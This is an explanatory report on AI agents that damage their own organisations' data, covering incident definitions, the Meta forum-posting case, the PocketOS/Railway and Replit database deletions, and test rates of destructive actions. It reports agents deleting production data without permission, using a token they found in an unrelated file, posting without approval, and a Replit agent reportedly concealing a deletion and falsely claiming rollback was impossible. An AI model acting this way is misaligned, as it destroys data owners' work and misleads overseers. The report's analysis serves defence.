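# Internally caused AI incidents: data loss and resource exhaustion from AI agents that staff connect to company systems

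## What is an internally caused AI security incident?

An internally caused AI security incident is harm to an organisation's data or computer systems that begins with the organisation's own AI agent and involves no attacker. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as editing files or calling online services. Employees now set up agents for everyday work and connect them to company documents, source code and cloud accounts. In internally caused incidents, some of these agents have deleted data, shown it to people not authorised to see it, or run up large bills.

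Security teams already have a routine for one accident of this sort, the lost laptop. If an employee leaves a computer on a train, the security team opens an incident even though nobody has attacked the company, because whoever finds the computer may be able to read what is on it. An agent incident also tends to start with an employee doing ordinary work, but unlike a lost laptop, an agent keeps acting until it finishes or something stops it.

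### How an agent acts on company systems

In January 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, asked industry for advice on securing AI agents. NIST described them as able to plan and take actions that affect real-world systems, sometimes with little or no human oversight (Collins, 2026, *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*).

A language model only produces text, and a program around it, often called the harness, carries out the actions. If an employee asks for the duplicate files in a project folder to be removed, the harness sends the model that request along with a list of tools for listing, reading and deleting files. The model produces a line of text in a fixed format that specifies a tool and the details of its use, for instance "list the files in this folder". The harness recognises the format, runs the command, and adds the result to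 the text that goes back to the model. The model might then produce a request to read two files with similar names, followed by a request to delete the older one. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary answer instead of a tool request, when it reaches a limit on steps or spending, or when a person stops it.

Each round builds on the text of earlier rounds. If the model mistakes one contract for a copy of another in round three, the error is still in its working text in round ten, and by then the harness may have deleted the original. The loop itself doesn't require a person to review any step. Many harnesses can pause for approval before a risky step, but employees can often switch the pause off, and they have a reason to when an agent asks for approval forty times an hour.

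To reach anything outside its own working area, the agent needs a connector, which links it to another system such as a file store or a code host, and a credential that the other system will accept. Employees commonly supply the credential through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account in another without sharing the password. The employee clicks "Allow", the file store issues a token (a string of characters that works like a pass), and the harness sends the token with every request. Alternatively, the employee copies an access key from a cloud provider's website into a settings file, or an administrator creates a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. An agent that runs on the employee's own computer may need none of this. Unless someone has restricted it, it can do whatever the logged-in user can do, including opening files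 that contain other keys.

An agent acts through delegated credentials, which give it the permissions of a person or a service. A file store can check whether the agent's token permits a deletion, but not whether the employee wanted it. The agent can therefore read, change, delete or spend anything allowed by its credentials or by others it can find while working. This is usually far more access than the task requires.

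Security specialists have begun to focus on the access that agents have to company systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, identifies OAuth grants, service accounts and access tokens as the layer through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 also discussed stronger control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

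### Events, near misses and incidents

Security specialists classify harm to data by which of three properties it damages. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data. Integrity means that the data is accurate and that nobody has altered it without authorization. Availability means that people can use the data when they need it. An agent that posts a salary list to the whole company causes exposure, the term used here for damage to confidentiality. An agent that overwrites figures in a ledger damages integrity. One that deletes the ledger damages availability, and if nobody can restore the ledger, the damage is data loss.

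*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard American guidance, distinguishes between events, adverse events and cybersecurity incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. The definition of a cybersecurity incident is narrower and comes from a 2014 federal statute. It covers an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates, or is about to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

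In the duplicate files example, listing the folder is an event, and deleting the only signed copy of a contract is an adverse event. It is debatable whether the deletion is also an incident under the first half of the statute, because "lawful authority" may or may not cover a program that held a valid token but did something its user never wanted. The second half is easier to apply, provided the company has a policy that the deletion broke.

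A near miss is an unintended action that was blocked or happened to do no harm. If the agent had tried to delete the contract but its token had been read-only, the company would have had a near miss. The statute has no separate category for near misses, so a blocked deletion might count as "imminent" jeopardy or might not count at all. Other schemes do have one. Near misses are worth recording because the same agent with a slightly broader token would have deleted the contract.

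### Definitions that require an attack

Much of the security profession defines an AI incident by the attack. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by four consultants at Deloitte Italy for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is a clear example. It defines an AI security incident as any event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of any data and tools it can reach, "through AI-specific attack vectors" that traditional security systems cannot identify. It lists prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which it follows as if they came from its user), poisoned training data, poisoned models, tool poisoning and misuse, and "rogue agent deployment".

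The phrase about data and tools within reach is useful because the damage usually occurs outside the AI system. However, requiring an attack excludes an agent that deletes a contract by mistake. "Rogue agent deployment" might cover that case, but the article does not define the phrase and lists it among attack scenarios.

Official US thinking has tended in the same direction. Every example incident that Nelson and colleagues give involves an attacker, from ransomware to phishing, although the statutory wording does not require one. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at the May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed that NIST use a category called "AI under attack", in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system and the AI is the object of the incident. Their examples include prompt injection, model theft and supply-chain compromise.

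It is sensible to define incidents this way because security teams exist largely to deal with adversaries. An adversary changes the work because they may still be inside the network, may be reading the team's messages, and may come back. If the definition included every software mistake, the team would get more tickets than it could handle. The lost laptop exposes a weakness in this argument, because companies already hand that case to the security team. Who can now read the data is a security question whether or not anybody planned the loss.

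### Definitions that require harm

The other family of definitions starts from the damage and is indifferent to motive. The best known is that of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets common standards, mainly for richer economies. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

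- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has almost the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to one of those harms but has not yet done so. OECD's *Name it to tame it* summarises the difference as one between actual and potential harm. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions unchanged and bases a reporting form on them.

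In the 2024 paper, "use" includes both intentional and unintentional misuse. The OECD definition also covers malfunctions and incidents that arise when agents interact with one another, and it counts financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. A staff-deployed agent that runs up a ruinous cloud bill has therefore caused an incident under this definition, even with no attacker and arguably no security failure.

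The OECD definition is broader than a security team would want because it also covers hate speech and copyright infringement during training. But it is narrower in one respect, because it requires a harm such as an injury, a disrupted power grid, a violated right or damaged property. If an agent deletes a shared folder and an administrator restores it within ten minutes at no cost, the company has temporarily lost the availability of its data. That is a security matter, but it is hard to point to any of those harms.

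Internally caused AI incidents include NIST's second proposed category, which Raunak and Cihon call "AI-induced incidents". In these, the AI causes harm because it is misused or malfunctions, not because its own security is breached. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, told the same workshop that AI incidents can be intentional or unintentional.

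A definition from October 2026 does not fit neatly into either family. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined an "SI control incident" in their published practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents (SI, for "super intelligence", is the current US administration's term for AI). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. The definition does not require an attacker or, strictly, any harm. A "control near-miss" falls short of a control incident but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is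 the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system is the target.

That comes close to what an office needs, but the practices mainly address training and evaluation. They may also apply to those who only deploy agents. NIST's longer-term plan has a similar gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes an update to the agency's incident guidance in which Part A covers cybersecurity incidents involving AI, while a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions is only "possible". In May, Raunak and Cihon had proposed that the work on malfunction concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, neither of which is threatened when an agent wipes a marketing department's shared drive.

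### The Meta case of March 2026

An incident at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, is a good test of these definitions. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported it in March 2026, based on internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its analysis on the forum as a reply, without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen the analysis, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

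The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong. The resulting change let some engineers see systems and data they had no permission to see, through what Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* calls a domino effect. The incident lasted almost two hours according to The Verge, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated it Sev 1, the second-highest grade on its internal scale.

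Meta confirmed the incident, but its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. Clayton said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by a footer marking it as automated and by the employee's own reply in the thread. Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the employee had known better or made other checks.

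This argument has considerable merit. The agent did not change any settings or open any data. If a colleague had posted the same bad advice, no one would call that colleague rogue. The person who made the change had the authority to make it and could have checked it first.

However, The Verge points out that a human colleague might have tested the advice, or thought harder, before sharing it. The agent also posted the answer without its user's approval, which removed the step at which the engineer might have read it and caught the error. But it is unclear whether the engineer meant to post the answer anyway. If so, the missing approval made little difference and all the harm came from the wrong content.

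Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, drew a different lesson in ITPro. He said the agent could cause a breach without privileged access because a person trusted its output. Limiting an agent's permissions may therefore not be enough to prevent incidents. Restricting this agent's access to user data would not have helped, though blocking it from posting might have.

The debate over whether the agent or the employee was to blame also leaves out other causes. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report indicated that additional, unspecified issues contributed to the breach. A well-defended system would probably not have let one person's change expose sensitive data to people across the company. The agent, the employee and the system each seem to have been necessary for the breach, and the public evidence doesn't show how to divide the blame more precisely.

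This case is not an AI security incident under the definition of Meghnagi and colleagues, because there was no attack. It almost certainly is one under the statutory wording in Nelson and colleagues, because people without authorisation could read confidential data. The OECD definition gives a less certain answer. Its word "indirectly" allows for a person acting between the AI and the harm, but the definition also requires actual harm. Engadget reports that a source told The Information there was no evidence anyone had used the access or made the data public. The case is an incident if exposure alone breaches a legal duty to protect personal data, but a hazard if harm begins only when somebody looks at the data.

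The OECD's own AI incident monitor labelled the Meta case an incident in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), but the label is weak evidence. An AI system generated the reasoning behind it, and the page carries a notice that its content does not represent the OECD's official views. The reasoning also relies partly on other cases in which agents attacked company systems and stole data, neither of which happened at Meta.

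This report counts the case as internally caused, though only just. People who should not have had access to the data could see it, which harms confidentiality whether or not anyone looked. No attacker took part, and the incident began when an agent took an unapproved action that put wrong advice in front of the person who followed it. If the engineer had read the answer privately and then pasted it into the forum, this would have been an ordinary human mistake, much like following a wrong answer from a website.

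### Four more boundaries

The table shows how three of the published definitions apply to five more events. The first row is a clear case, and the other four are disputed.

| Event | Attack-based (Meghnagi and colleagues) | Harm-based (Perset and Aranda) | Control incident (National Law Review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a shared folder by mistake | No | Yes, if the loss costs money or breaches a legal duty | Yes, if the action was significant and broke the operator's limits |
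| Outsider's prompt injection makes an agent leak files | Yes | Yes, if harm follows | No: the action counts as instructed |
| Employee uses an agent to wreck data on purpose | Unclear | Yes, if harm follows | No: someone instructed it |
| Fault in a vendor's product makes an agent do damage | No, unless an attacker planted the fault | Yes, as a malfunction | Depends on what the agent itself did |
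| Unapproved agent does no harm | No | Hazard, if harm is plausible | No; at most a near-miss |

Prompt injection is the hardest of these to exclude in practice. The October 2026 practices place it outside the term because the agent did what an adversary told it to do. The TechRadar article objects that this leaves a blind spot for the organisations affected, and from their side the objection is fair. The customer list is gone whether a hidden command or a misreading led the agent to send it out. The distinction still matters later, because an injection means that someone outside wanted the data and may have it. But the two may look identical in the logs on the first morning, so responders should expect to start on some incidents without knowing which kind they have.

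A related case does count as internally caused. Suppose an agent reads the line "delete the existing database before you begin" in an old setup guide and deletes the database. The guide's author wrote that line years ago for human readers in a different situation. The agent has mistaken text for an instruction, as in an injection, but no adversary is involved.

The definition used here excludes employees who misuse an agent on purpose, because they are attackers. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse, and Raunak and Cihon put malicious use in the same category as malfunction. That makes sense for a government counting harms, but a company has to handle misuse and malfunction differently. If a salesperson tells an agent to copy the client list before leaving for a competitor, the agent has worked as it should, and the case belongs with lawyers and the personnel department. The definition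 does include carelessness. If the same salesperson turns off the approval prompts to save time and the agent then deletes the client list, the incident counts because the salesperson broke a rule but never meant the harm.

Whether an incident involving a fault in a vendor's product counts as internally caused depends on where the harm begins. Most companies rent the model and often the harness too, so "the organisation's own agent" has to mean an agent that the organisation or its staff set up or run, whoever built it. If a faulty update makes that agent misread file paths and delete the wrong folder, the incident is internally caused, even if the vendor ends up paying. If the vendor's servers leak customers' stored conversations while no customer's agent is doing anything unusual, the incident is the vendor's, and the customer handles it like any other breach at a supplier. This classification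 does not decide who is liable. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the May workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, which suggests that many current contracts don't cover these matters well.

Some unapproved agents have done nothing wrong, such as one that an employee connected to the company calendar without asking anybody and that has worked well for months. Under the second half of the statutory definition, this can already be an incident, because breaching an acceptable use policy is enough. In OECD terms it is at most a hazard. The OECD's treatment is more useful here, because if every unapproved agent is an incident, a response team can't judge urgency from the word, and employees learn that disclosing an agent gets them an incident file. The company still has good reason to find the agent and decide what it may do.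 If the agent tries to cancel the chief executive's meetings, the attempt is a near miss if the calendar blocks it and the start of an incident if the calendar accepts it.

### The working definition

From here on, an internally caused AI incident means harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems that begins with an organisation's own agent, with no attacker in the causal chain. The definition takes its kinds of harm from the security tradition and follows the OECD in disregarding motive. "Own agent" includes agents that the employer never approved or does not know about. "Attacker" includes a member of staff who means to do damage. The agent need not be solely at fault, since a person may carry out the last step, as at Meta, and weak controls may let the damage spread.

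Overspending by an agent is harder to classify as a loss of availability. When an agent uses up a shared quota and other people's programs stop, those people have clearly lost availability. When it only runs up a bill of $50,000 overnight, every system still works and no data has moved. This report counts such a bill as resource exhaustion too, because the agent has used capacity or budget that the organisation needed for something else. This stretches the word "availability" somewhat, but the alternative is to leave runaway bills to the finance department, which cannot revoke an agent's credentials and will often learn of the problem only when the invoice arrives.

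## How does an agent destroy data that nobody asked it to delete?

An agent that destroys data is usually doing some other job when the model produces a request to delete something. The agent's credentials permit the deletion, and nothing delays the request long enough for a person to object. The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 is a good case to study because both PocketOS and its cloud provider have published detailed accounts.

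### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a company that rents out cloud servers and storage. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. Railway's side comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which appeared on the company's blog a few days later. The agent was Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The two accounts together give this sequence:

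1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the system expected.
3. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files.
4. It looked for a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.
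5. It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging. This step rests on the agent's own later explanation, which is weak evidence because a model composes such explanations after the event.
6. It sent a single "volumeDelete" request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on.
7. The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself.

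The deletion took nine seconds. It happened on Friday 24 April, because Crane's post places it on a Friday afternoon, one day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April. Some accounts, such as Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026), give the date as 25 April, which is probably the day Crane wrote the post.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored its service from the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. The rental firms had lost three months of reservations and new customer accounts, so on Saturday morning they had no record of people who arrived to collect vehicles. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data. That figure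 is how long Crane had waited for an answer, though it is sometimes taken for the length of the outage. The firms were working again by then, with large gaps in their records.

On Monday 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. PocketOS therefore lost the use of its recent records for about three days.

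The source of the recovered data is less clear. Abdelwahab says the API call made the volume's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, which suggests they may have survived. He also says Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He doesn't say which copy the company used. Crane could not have known on the Saturday that either existed.

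### Which condition mattered most?

PocketOS lost its data because the agent chose to delete it, the token permitted the deletion, the API carried it out immediately with no way to undo it, and the same command could also delete the backups. Changing any one of these would have saved most or all of the data, though some of the changes are much easier to rely on than others.

The agent would not have deleted the data or caused the outage if it had stopped to ask about the mismatch. However, nobody can guarantee that a model will stop, and people make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier a Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, described deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call and losing a production database. A Railway employee replied that the call deleted a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied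 only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's documentation already described this danger.

A narrower token might have helped, but the two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane writes that every Railway token has complete control of the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment such as staging. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both agree that this token could delete anything in the account.

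A token limited to staging would probably have stopped the deletion, since the volume belonged to production. But Crane's token was for managing web addresses, and if those addresses belonged to the live service, any token suited to that job would have had to work in production. The limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, and Crane also wants limits on which commands it allows. A token that could only change web addresses could not have deleted the volume. The agent also could not have used a token that it could not find, for instance because nobody had left it in a file on the computer.

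The API had no confirmation step because companies also use it in automatic scripts that release new software, often with no person present to answer a question. A simple "are you sure?" would have done little, because an agent can send a second request as easily as the first. Crane proposes a confirmation that the agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. That would have prevented the deletion if the person had read the message carefully and noticed which volume it named.

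A recent backup stored elsewhere would have limited the damage, though it would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. If PocketOS had kept a nightly copy that the token could not access, it would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

### Soft delete and separate backups

Railway changed its API to use soft deletes, which mark data for deletion but erase it only after a set period, so the owner can cancel in the meantime. The API now gives users 48 hours to cancel, as Railway's dashboard already did. Railway also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

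If this rule had been in force on 24 April, the agent could still have made the same mistake, found the token and sent the deletion request, and Railway would have accepted it. The live service would probably still have failed, because its database would have been gone. But Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have cancelled the deletion with more than 47 hours to spare. PocketOS would have had a short outage instead of three days without its recent records. The rule would have worked however broad the token was and whatever the model had assumed about staging. Of all the possible changes, this one would most reliably have saved the data, and Railway had already built it for dashboard users.

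Forty-eight hours can pass before anyone notices the deletion, though. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the provider erases it at six on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. Users will complain about a missing booking system well before then, but people might not look at an archive of old contracts for a month. The period also protects the data only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to shorten the period.

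Soft delete also covers only the deletion of a volume. In May 2026 another customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after accidentally replacing a volume. According to the reply, the 48 hours applied to a deleted volume but not to one that the customer had wiped. Another customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had run a database command that removes a whole group of tables. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to cancel. This customer asked Railway to search its disaster backups, believing that Railway had done so for PocketOS. An agent with access to a database can run the same command, and it can also delete systems indirectly by changing the code that defines them.

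Separate backups help in more of these cases. In its guide to backing up databases, Railway warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so it recommends logical dumps, which export the database's contents to a file that a company can keep with another provider. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which restores a separate copy of the database from an archive. According to Railway's documentation, the archive has its own storage, but switching the feature off deletes that storage. An agent with a token for the whole account might therefore still be able to destroy both the database and the archive, so a backup needs its own credentials as well as its own location.

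### The Swedish television edit

A backup failure is also the best-established part of an October 2026 case in which the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent had deleted the edited season. The story spread through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

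TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, confirmed that the edit was gone and that the premiere would move from 22 November to 2027. Its explanation changed. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a spokesman first blamed a technical fault, and TV4 said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that the case did not involve an AI agent acting on its own, that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found the cause to be a "human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

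Lindqvist's statement left open the possibility that an agent had followed somebody's careless instruction, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interpreted it as not ruling AI out. But the investigation found that the cause was human error and no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 has not published the details, and a broadcaster may prefer a simple explanation. However, the only evidence that an agent was involved is what unnamed sources told one newspaper. Unless more evidence emerges, this should not count as an agent incident.

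The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again. It lost the editing, which took hundreds of days of work according to Aftonbladet's report, summarised in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026). A working backup would have saved that work whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

### The Replit deletion

The agent's part in an earlier case is not in doubt. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. During a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, the agent deleted the application's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

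Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible", Fortune (2025) reported. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025). Other parts of the story rest on Lemkin's account, including his claim that he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr also says the agent tried to conceal the deletion and "panicked" when database queries came back empty. The empty queries may well have triggered the deletion, but "panicked" is the agent's description of itself.

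The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. As at PocketOS, the loss looked permanent at first but was not. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started over, its mistake about recovery would have done more harm than the deletion.

At PocketOS, the agent reached production through a token that Crane had never meant it to use. Lemkin's agent already had access to live data because Replit used a single database for both testing and live data at the time. SaaStr says its team had never imagined this. In response, Replit gave each application separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development database by default. It also improved its restore function and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

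Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion as long as the agent had no other route to the live one. Replit's documentation now includes a sample request that checks which database a published application uses. One step looks for any other database connection the user has added to the project's stored secrets. If a user saves the live database's password there, the agent may be able to reach the live data despite the separation.

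### Why written instructions did not prevent the deletions

Lemkin's code freeze consisted only of written instructions to the agent. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time, so the eleven warnings did not change what the agent could do. Training makes a model likely to follow such instructions, but the harness doesn't check whether it does.

Small failure rates add up over a long project. Suppose a model breaks a clear rule in one of every 10,000 requests. Over a project of 5,000 requests, the chance of at least one violation is about 39%, if each request carries the same independent risk. Repeating the rule in capitals may lower the rate, but nobody can predict by how much.

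A written rule may also fail to cover what an agent does. PocketOS's agent was running under a rule against destructive commands, but the wording it quoted in its explanation to Crane covered commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most people would see that the rule's purpose applied even more strongly to a live database, but a model won't necessarily extend it that way. Even a perfectly worded rule against deleting production data could have failed here, because the agent had apparently mistaken the volume for part of staging.

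A limit set outside the model applies even when the model makes a mistake. If a token lacks permission to delete a volume, the server refuses the request, whether the model has confused production with staging or failed to follow an instruction. By contrast, Crane calls system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, "advisory, not enforcing".

A sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's December 2025 system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, the cloud version of the company's agent runs in an isolated container with network access off by default. An agent confined this way could not have sent a request to Railway's API, even with the token. But it also can't do legitimate work that needs the network, which gives users a reason to turn network access on.

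A limit also has to cover every route to the data. When one of Prisma's database tools detects that an agent is using it, it blocks its most destructive commands until a person consents. Prisma says this is not enough. Railway had safeguards in its dashboard, but PocketOS's agent avoided them by using the API.

Limits outside the model can fail as well. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from making changes, was enforced. But engineers can fix a bug in a permission check and test the fix, while they have no comparable way to prove that a model will always obey a written instruction.

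Developers now tend to use both approaches. After users of GPT-5.6 reported deleted files in July 2026, an OpenAI engineering lead said the company would revise its written instructions to the model, which work only if the model follows them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). The company would also steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness, neither of which depends on the model following instructions.

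### How often models take destructive actions in tests

Better training can make these mistakes rarer, and some developers now measure them and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI identified one cause in its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes that a user had made during the task. An agent might, for example, treat an unfamiliar edit as an error and undo it.

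A harmless-sounding request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that erase files permanently, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI added a simulated user to the model's training who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also built a new test of destructive actions to check whether the training worked.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates for a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model PocketOS was using) 8.2%, and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Anthropic was fairly confident that the reckless behaviour it had seen in earlier versions of Mythos Preview came from attempts to finish users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

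In a second test, Anthropic took records of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission. It cut each record just before the destructive action and had both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview continue from that point. Another language model then judged whether the new action was destructive. *Claude Code*, a companion page to the same summary, reports that on the records from Opus 4.6, that model acted destructively again about 40% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so about 15% of the time.

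These percentages are high because every record had already led to a destructive action once, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Using records of Opus 4.6's own failures also puts that model at a disadvantage, but Mythos Preview did better on records of its own failures too. The 40% figure means that Opus 4.6 usually did something else when it returned to the same situation, so a developer learns very little from replaying an incident once and seeing the agent behave well.

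Later results are mixed. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that reckless and destructive actions were substantially less common than with Opus 4.7. In simulations of internal use at OpenAI, however, the rate of destructive behaviour rose from 0.003% with GPT-5.5 to 0.019% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a developer's article about OpenAI's June system card. That is roughly a sixfold increase, although the figures are rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from about five to eight. In the card, OpenAI attributes the problem partly to overeagerness and to the model's assumption that it may do anything nobody has clearly forbidden.

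OpenAI's rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI simulated everyday use while Anthropic's replay test began at moments when a model had already gone wrong. The everyday rate is more useful to a company deciding how much access to give its agents. If 0.019% is the rate per task, a company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a week should expect about two destructive actions a week.

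## What can go wrong when an agent is connected to a document store?

An agent can do harm in a document store without deleting anything, by showing people text they should not read. Shared drives, mailboxes and sites on SharePoint (Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents) hold such text.

Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* explains that, through the usual connector, an agent can get any file that the employee who authorised it could open. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, similarly uses company data only if the user has permission to view it. Neither arrangement gives an agent more access than the employee has, but employees often have far more access than anyone intended.

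### Files shared too widely

In *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Minasyan (2025) attributes most over-sharing inside companies to settings rather than bad intentions. Someone may leave a site open to the whole company or send a link that is open to everyone by default. A folder's permissions may also stop matching those of the site that contains it.

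Until recently, the effort of searching kept most of these files private. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security firm Zenity, argues that companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on inconvenience to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired or frustrated (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Zenity profits from this worry, but a simple calculation supports his argument.

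Suppose an employee can open 200,000 files, including 2,000 that colleagues shared by mistake. (All the numbers are invented.) Most of the 2,000 are dull, but 20, such as a list of planned redundancies, would do real harm if the wrong person read them. Opening all the files at random, one a minute, would take the employee about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. Finding even one of the 20 harmful files would take about a month on average, so hardly anyone would try.

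Ordinary search software could already cover all 200,000 files, but a person had to think of the right search terms and pick a file from the results. An employee writing goals for the next quarter had no reason to search for "redundancies". An agent writes its own searches and reads the results itself. If it reads 50 files per request, chosen at random from the 200,000, it will read a harmful one about once in every 200 requests. If 500 employees with similar access each make ten requests a day, their agents will read a harmful file about 25 times a day.

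Real searches aren't random. A question about next year's plans could easily lead to the redundancy list, while one about travel expenses may never do so. The agent may also read a file without using it in the answer. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Even so, a file that once took a month to find can now turn up when nobody is looking for it.

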